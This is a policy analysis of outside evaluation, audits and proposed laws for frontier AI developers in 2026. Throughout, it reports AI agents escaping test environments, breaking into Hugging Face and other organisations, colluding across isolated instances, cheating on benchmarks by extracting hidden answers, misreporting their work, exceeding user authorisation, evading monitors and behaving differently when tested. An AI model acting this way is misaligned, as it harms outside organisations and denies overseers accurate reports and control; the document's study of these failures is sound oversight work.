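Outside evaluators got deeper access in 2026, after OpenAI's models, during internal testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From 21 July, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, worked inside OpenAI for three weeks as a trial. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

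In September, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce, a research group, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inside of neural networks, will analyse models while they train, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

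The fourth is Apollo Research, which has published the most about its terms. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. The table compares Apollo's terms with those of the summer pilot.

| | METR and Redwood | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | Four months |
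| People | One from each organisation | Six |
| What they could or can see | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Selected models, including unreleased ones; snapshots from training; training data; behaviour that monitors flagged; researchers |
| What they publish | A broad summary; OpenAI received the full 61 pages | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limits |
| What OpenAI can remove | Sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
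| Can they tell readers about removals? | Not independently | Yes, including how a removal affects the conclusions |

The right to describe what is missing is the biggest improvement. Apollo's terms for conversations with staff are stricter. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a model once disabled its own monitor during internal use and that nobody recorded it, Apollo can't publish this unless it finds independent evidence or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers this and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

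Altman had promised more than this. An employee can usually look around and follow up on something odd, while OpenAI gives its assessors access based on "what each evaluation needs". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors and useful questions, but that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. He adds that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the earlier pledge. It is less clear how far Anthropic has got with its own pledge.

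An evaluator who has read OpenAI's source code could go to work for a competitor the next year. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* addresses this risk with rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These rules also weaken the case for restricting what evaluators see, because someone who can't take a secret to a rival is safer to trust with it.

### Is voluntary testing good enough?

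One argument for voluntary testing is speed. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A regulator that had to issue a formal order and allow time for an appeal would have taken longer. Agreements are also easier to change than statutes, which is useful because dangerous capabilities may differ from year to year.

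Supporters also argue that companies share more with people they trust. For example, no legislator would have thought to demand the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, and a company that testers can punish might bring lawyers to every meeting. This is plausible, but voluntary access has barely been compared with compulsory access. The European Commission can compel access to a model, but it has had its enforcement powers only since August. Bank supervisors routinely read confidential records without needing the bank's consent, so secrecy alone doesn't rule out compulsion.

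Critics have a good case on selective access. Semafor pointed out that a company that officials never briefed has to decide whether to join a scheme it cannot read. Nolan (2026) reports the fear that Washington may be "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that the public will not learn the criteria or the reasoning behind any result, and The Next Web calls the arrangement a de facto gate that companies can't publicly challenge. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework.

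It is reasonable for the government to keep its cyber threshold secret. If it published the threshold, a developer could tune a model to score just below it, and foreign intelligence services would learn what American officials consider dangerous. But the June order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold, not the rest of the framework. Publishing the rules on confidentiality and on how officials choose trusted partners would give an attacker little. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which is a weak reason for withholding them.

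The other serious objection is that the testers cannot delay a release. AP notes that developers can limit outside evaluators' access or do without them. Developers reply that a disaster would ruin them, so they have every reason to fix what testers find. OpenAI's response to the British reports supports this, though those fixes didn't require it to give up a launch. A harder case would be a weakness that takes three months to fix when a competitor is releasing next week. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer alone decides what to do about it.

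The export controls on Anthropic's models show that the government can intervene when it is worried enough. But that power is a poor substitute for a testing regime, because it exists to control exports and has no published safety standard for developers to prepare for. Some bills in Congress would make CAISI's testing compulsory, so developers would at least know in advance what they have to submit.

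## How reliable are the safety tests that developers run themselves?

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own tests, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes. Outside audits would be most useful if developers break their own rules or their tests give misleading results, and there is some evidence of both.

### Late and missing reports

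In 2023 Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without one, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

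No American law required these reports at the time. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their risk summaries by the time of release, so they can be fined for publishing late. Incomplete reports are harder to deal with. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, the version meant for the hardest problems.

A company that reports late may still have run the tests, but outsiders can't question the results in time to delay the launch. A deadline with a penalty would fix this more cheaply than an audit, but an audit could also establish when the company ran each test and on which version of the model.

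### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk.

OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards for such models, in case a model deceives its developers or sabotages safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have launched the model without them. If so, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

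OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model, though the company said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

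OpenAI wrote this rule, decided what it meant and ran the tests that showed the rule did not apply. An auditor could have found out whether OpenAI's staff read the rule that way before the launch, and how close the model came to the limit on the substitute tests. But a regulator or a court, not an auditor, would have to settle what the ambiguous sentence requires.

### The AI Safety Index

The most systematic outside comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using published material and the companies' answers to a survey, with a cut-off date of 3 June. The institute then averaged the experts' grades. The table shows the overall grades and those for the two areas closest to pre-release testing.

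| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

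The reviewers found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

These grades are opinions about what companies disclose. A company that tested carefully would still get a low grade if it published nothing, and good descriptions of weaker tests might earn a high one. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and two of the seven reviewers founded advocacy groups, so a sceptic could also dispute how strictly they graded. The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than their letter grades, but even a high rank gives limited reassurance. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk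 assessment, and OpenAI lost control of one of its own tests less than six weeks after the cut-off date.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

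Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The argument is serious, but every company can make it at the same time. The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. They recommended that Anthropic reverse its change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

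An audit would not remove the competitive pressure, and a rule that bound all the companies would do more to reduce it. An auditor could check whether a company that cites its rivals really had no lead over them, but would need to know how far the rivals had got.

Developers do sometimes slow down despite competition, though. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it also paused some training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic was insisting at the time that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on, and that both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI restarted its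 large training run on 28 August.

OpenAI also asked California to make SB 53 stricter, a year after lobbying against the law. An expert told Fortune (2026) that a stricter law might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering its competitors. Even if that is one of OpenAI's motives, the company could still be right that the law should be stricter.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but cancelled the launch in late September because of its own test results. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misdescribed what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

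The model was less likely than its predecessor to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This improvement may be related to the fault, since a model that has learned to push past obstacles may treat a user's limit as another obstacle. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the right balance was difficult to find.

This is the best evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release. OpenAI gave up a launch that was weeks away, though no regulator had ordered it to. But the decision was easier because GPT-6 Astra was already available to customers and OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after its agents' break-ins.

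In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That seems similar to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The new model's fault may have been much milder, or OpenAI may have changed what it would accept. An auditor with the pass mark and the test results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra could find out.

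Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. GPT-6 Astra sometimes took an action even after reasoning that it was outside its permitted scope.

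The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the figure does not describe what a customer would encounter. It also warned that the model might have detected that it was in a simulation. Still, the two cases count against the assumption that outside testing is the stronger check. OpenAI cancelled a launch after its own staff found a problem, whereas the institute had no power to delay a launch over the problem it found.

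### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already affected the results of tests for misaligned behaviour. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI explains that more capable models are better at spotting made-up data, inconsistent replies from software tools, and obstacles that look planted. A test that seemed real to one generation of models may therefore look artificial to the next. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

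Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions a test in its written reasoning. Apollo Research found such mentions in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast. Forkast reports 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to interpret, because a model can suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

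In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how well six models at OpenAI respected warnings they came across during a test task and at comparable moments in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the obvious fear that models behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

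The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain the result. Suppose an agent is tidying a folder and finds a note telling it not to delete anything. If it thinks the test is about respecting warnings, it stops. But developers also test whether models resist malicious instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file. An agent that mistakes the note for one of these instructions will ignore it and fail. Models that guessed the purpose correctly passed 61.3% of the time, while those that made this mistake passed 22.8% of the time.

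Hsu and Arnesen tested this with an experiment. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the evaluation's correct purpose raised the score substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered the score. The study covers only six models, and its test cases match real ones only approximately. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so such a test may still be useful for ranking models even if its scores are wrong.

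The error seems to go the other way for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, the error from evaluation awareness can go either way, so nobody can correct for it by simply adding or subtracting a few points.

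Independent testers also get conflicting results. The safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026 and found that two Anthropic models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, each exploited loopholes in 4.1% of cases, according to iAfrica. On a benchmark that peralice and colleagues are developing, the rates were about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. Neither group works for Anthropic, and their results differ on both how often the models cheat and whether one cheats more than the other. Different tasks probably explain much of this. An audit that only ran another set of tests would add another estimate without settling the disagreement.

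*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey presented in 2026, discusses remedies such as making tests more like real use and keeping information about tests out of the training data. OpenAI monitors how its models behave when its staff use them for work, and gives "auditor agents" a lot of computing power to search for bad behaviour. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and making up records to replace lost ones. Both methods have limits, since a monitor can miss bad behaviour and staff use models differently from customers.

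Outsiders most lack records of real use. Hsu and Arnesen could discover that their test was misleading only because they could compare it with logs from Codex. An auditor who could read such logs would learn more than one who only ran new tests. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien recommends standardising outside evaluators' access and wants policymakers to make sure that models' reasoning stays readable.

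### Eleven hours or 270

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. If a model can do most of the longest tasks, the set has no harder ones to show where it would start to fail. METR had already said in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

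GPT-5.6 Sol added another difficulty in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Everything then depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
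| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each choice is defensible. A model that reads the answer to a ten-hour task has not shown that it can do the task itself, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But the model may have been able to do the work, and exploiting a loophole is a skill that matters for safety. The second interval is so wide because leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks.

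METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but because its own test had failed, it based this largely on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. METR also cautioned that the public should not treat its work as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

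METR found the cheating reassuring in one way, because it was easy to see, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour. Six months later, Gray Swan recorded the lowest rate of loophole-seeking, 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, but the system card that thezvi quotes reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors in some tests. METR thinks that a traditional pre-release test cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour, and that telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

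### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. According to MacRumors (2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. They got out of the test environment, compromised accounts at other organisations and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main purpose seemed to be finding out how the evaluation scored them.

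The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Two weeks before the attack, METR had published findings that showed the same tendency on a small scale, in GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to get at hidden tests and answers. Nothing obliged OpenAI to respond to those findings by making its next test more secure.

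An audit tied to public release would have come at the wrong time. The unreleased model's audit might not have begun. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general release on 9 July, so its audit would have finished by then, two days before the attack. To prevent the break-in, an auditor would have had to inspect the test environment and check how it contained the agents. The auditor might still have missed the weakness, since OpenAI's own engineers had.

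Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, some of them run months earlier. It later halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's changes dealt more with how it handles unreleased models. It lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of its models, and monitoring of everything the agents do, including their written reasoning. A model must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. In July, the Safety Index had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a model spreads through the company instead of afterwards.

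These measures were tested in practice on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to work offline found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but training continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This time the company found the problem itself and disclosed it within five days.

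## What has been proposed to make pre-release audits mandatory?

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made the largest AI developers hire external auditors and build a way to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, he asked state agencies how to require a shutdown mechanism and independent checks on safety frameworks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

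The several proposals for mandatory checks differ mainly in how much power they take from the developer. The mildest would make a developer pay someone to check its safety plan. Others would have the government test each model but leave the release decision to the developer. The strongest would let officials stop a release.

### Checking the developer's own plan

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft describes a process like this:

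1. The developer writes, publishes and follows a safety framework, as it already must in California.
2. It hires an independent verification organisation, a private body that CAISI has licensed. CAISI can revoke the licence if the organisation loses its independence or its methods become obsolete.
3. The organisation examines the company's internal material. It checks whether the developer follows its framework, and also whether the framework is good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable.
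4. It reports to CAISI and to any state attorney general who has asked to receive the reports. Violations can cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

The check on quality goes further than Illinois's audit duty because a verification organisation could report whether the company's own rules were too weak, as well as whether the company had followed them.

The audits would take place every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A company would have to publish its own risk assessment by the time it released a model, but it could release the model without waiting for an auditor. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that it would not need to wait for government approval either.

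In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. This would override state safety laws and AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, objects that AB 2013 applies to developers of every size, including start-ups and open-source teams. The criticism is fair, but the draft would also end the summary requirement for the largest developers, and its safety frameworks would not replace the summaries.

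*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft. Critics of its limits on the states included the consumer group Public Citizen and the trade union federation AFL-CIO. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as "the basis for productive dialogue".

### The FRONTIER Act

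The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. Its safety rules went into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced in July. The act sorts developers by their revenue and spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

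The spending test would cover most start-ups that raise billions before they sell much, which the state laws' revenue test does not. But some substantial companies would not face the stricter check. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, earned $2 billion last year, $1 billion the year before and $500 million the year before that. With a total of $3.5 billion, it would need only the compliance audit, however dangerous its model was.

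A verification organisation has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Read literally, this test is lenient. If a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and a 10% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, the expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. The benefits might also go mostly to the company and its customers, while strangers bear the risk. The Commerce Department could write stricter minimum requirements for frameworks, but the definition of acceptable risk would remain.

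The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary stop a model, a power the June summary does not mention. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, then for 90 days on a full written one. Together these orders could last about four and a half months before the Secretary needed a fresh finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the government must justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

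This power would cover harm before release, which an audit at launch would not. The bill also counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. But these orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent the government from using export controls as it did against Anthropic in June, depending on the reasons it gave.

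The July version would also stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. This restriction is narrower than the one in the June draft, and AB 2013 would probably survive it because the training data summaries it requires have a different purpose. Trahan has since been reworking the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

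### Where verification organisations come from

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield did much to develop the idea of licensing private bodies to check AI companies. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), she and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments cannot write technical rules fast enough for AI. They proposed that a government instead choose the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed.

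For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum number of serious crashes per million miles. One private regulator might rely on simulations and another on sensors in every car. After a year, officials could compare the crash rates of the companies each regulator supervised.

Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted a version of this model for AI. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports the FRONTIER Act for a similar reason. He argues that licensing lets the methods change as AI does, whereas technical standards written into a statute would go out of date.

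The argument for licensing verifiers is much stronger for frequent harms, such as car crashes, than for rare catastrophes. A government could license a bad verifier for ten years without seeing a disaster, and revoking the licence after one would be too late to prevent it. Officials would therefore have to judge verifiers by their methods, which requires the technical expertise that licensing was supposed to make less necessary. Competition could also favour the least demanding verifiers.

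The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by requiring officials to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has checked turn out to lack adequate safeguards. A verifier can keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing, though it may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness. Verifiers faced less risk under the June draft, which would have protected them from lawsuits over losses caused by models they had audited.

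California has begun to build such a system through two recent laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. An analysis by the California Assembly describes an earlier plan, sponsored by Fathom, in which ordinary auditors would check whether a system met legal requirements and verification organisations would check whether it went well beyond them. The two laws help create auditors, but frontier developers in California still have no general duty to hire one.

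### Government testing without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would test the models' capabilities and safeguards and could recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response, but it could release the model even if CAISI advised against it. It could also release the model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline.

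Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, annotated the proposal line by line. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the system would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, because permission would be automatic if it missed a deadline. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

American drug law once had a similar rule. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration did not act on its application within a set period, initially 60 days. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the reviewer Frances Kelsey thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. By the time the company gave up, doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962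 Congress required companies to get the agency's approval before selling any new drug. Kelsey had relied on a delay that the law did not plainly give her, and an AI evaluator under OpenAI's plan might not have that option.

OpenAI's argument for the deadline is reasonable, because without one an underfunded agency could hold up every new model, including ones that posed little danger. But an extension would deal with most of that problem, especially if the law also gave CAISI enough money. The June House draft would have authorised $100 million a year, compared with the $10 million CAISI gets now according to AP, or $15 million according to Trahan's office.

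OpenAI also wants Congress to override state frontier safety laws. Khan warns that a bill could do this on the day it took effect, while the federal tests, definitions and trained auditors might take years to put in place. Companies could then be free of the state rules before a working federal system existed. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until CAISI was ready.

### Power to stop a release

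*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, was an early proposal for licensing frontier models. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to make released models safe, and that models can spread quickly. They recommended safety standards, registration and reporting to inform regulators, and a way to make companies comply. A regulator could penalise breaches, or require developers to get a licence before releasing a model and perhaps before training it.

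The paper's many contributors included Hadfield and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They acknowledged that a licensing system could help established companies keep out competitors and that companies might gain too much influence over the regulator. They offered licensing as an option for the most dangerous models, not for AI in general.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has been before Congress since 2025. It would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to an Energy Department testing programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

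In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another approach. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' follow-up, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), adds that the Commerce Secretary could demand evidence that a company was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), no text was public at the time, so it was unclear what "reasonable" meant and how easily officials could act.

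Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic also proposed a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could stop or reverse the release of a model that failed, according to Khan. Companies with large safety teams may find such a system easier to comply with than newcomers would, so Anthropic's support is weak evidence that others could afford it.

California released a plan on 18 November that combines licensed verifiers with an emergency power. Hadfield was one of the plan's four expert advisers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Verifiers would turn these standards into tests and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News'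 *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

State officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the mildest measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. A failed test alone would presumably not justify an order.

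The shutdown power would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, which ended before OpenAI realised its agents were probably responsible. Outside testing during development would have had a better chance of preventing the attack, if the testers had examined how OpenAI contained its agents. California's plan would also let the state cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, which is a much larger intervention than an audit.

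The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | When | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | The developer, within federal minimum rules | Licensed private organisations | Every six months | No official, on safety grounds |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer, within federal minimum rules | Private auditors; licensed organisations for the very largest developers | Yearly audits; continuing assessment of the very largest | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
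| OpenAI's proposal | CAISI, with developers' help | CAISI | Before release | Nobody |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | The Energy Department | Before release | A developer cannot lawfully skip the tests |
| Senate talks | A legal duty of care, still undefined | Developers supply evidence; government auditors can test | Undecided | The government, subject to the courts |
| California's report | The state | Licensed private organisations | Training, development and deployment | State officials, in an emergency |

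### How much an audit can establish

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how audits differ. The higher the level, the less an auditor has to take on trust. Without such levels, two companies could both say that an outsider had audited them, even if one auditor had spent a week reading documents and the other a year inside the company.

At level 1, auditors examine particular AI systems for a limited time. They need better access to a model than the public has and some confidential information, but they rely heavily on what the company tells them. The best outside testing had roughly reached this level when the paper appeared in January 2026. At level 2, auditors examine the whole organisation, so they also need internal documents and interviews with staff. At level 3, they need enough access to records and systems to check the company's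 most important claims themselves. Level 4 adds continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors, which might be enough for a treaty between countries that don't trust each other.

In the dispute over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could check more at each level. A level 1 auditor could repeat the tests that found no long-range autonomy in the model. At level 2, the auditor could ask the safety team how it had understood the rule before launch and read the emails from that time. At level 3, the auditor could search the training and testing records for results that OpenAI had left out. Only a level 4 audit could make anyone fairly confident that the company had not kept separate records.

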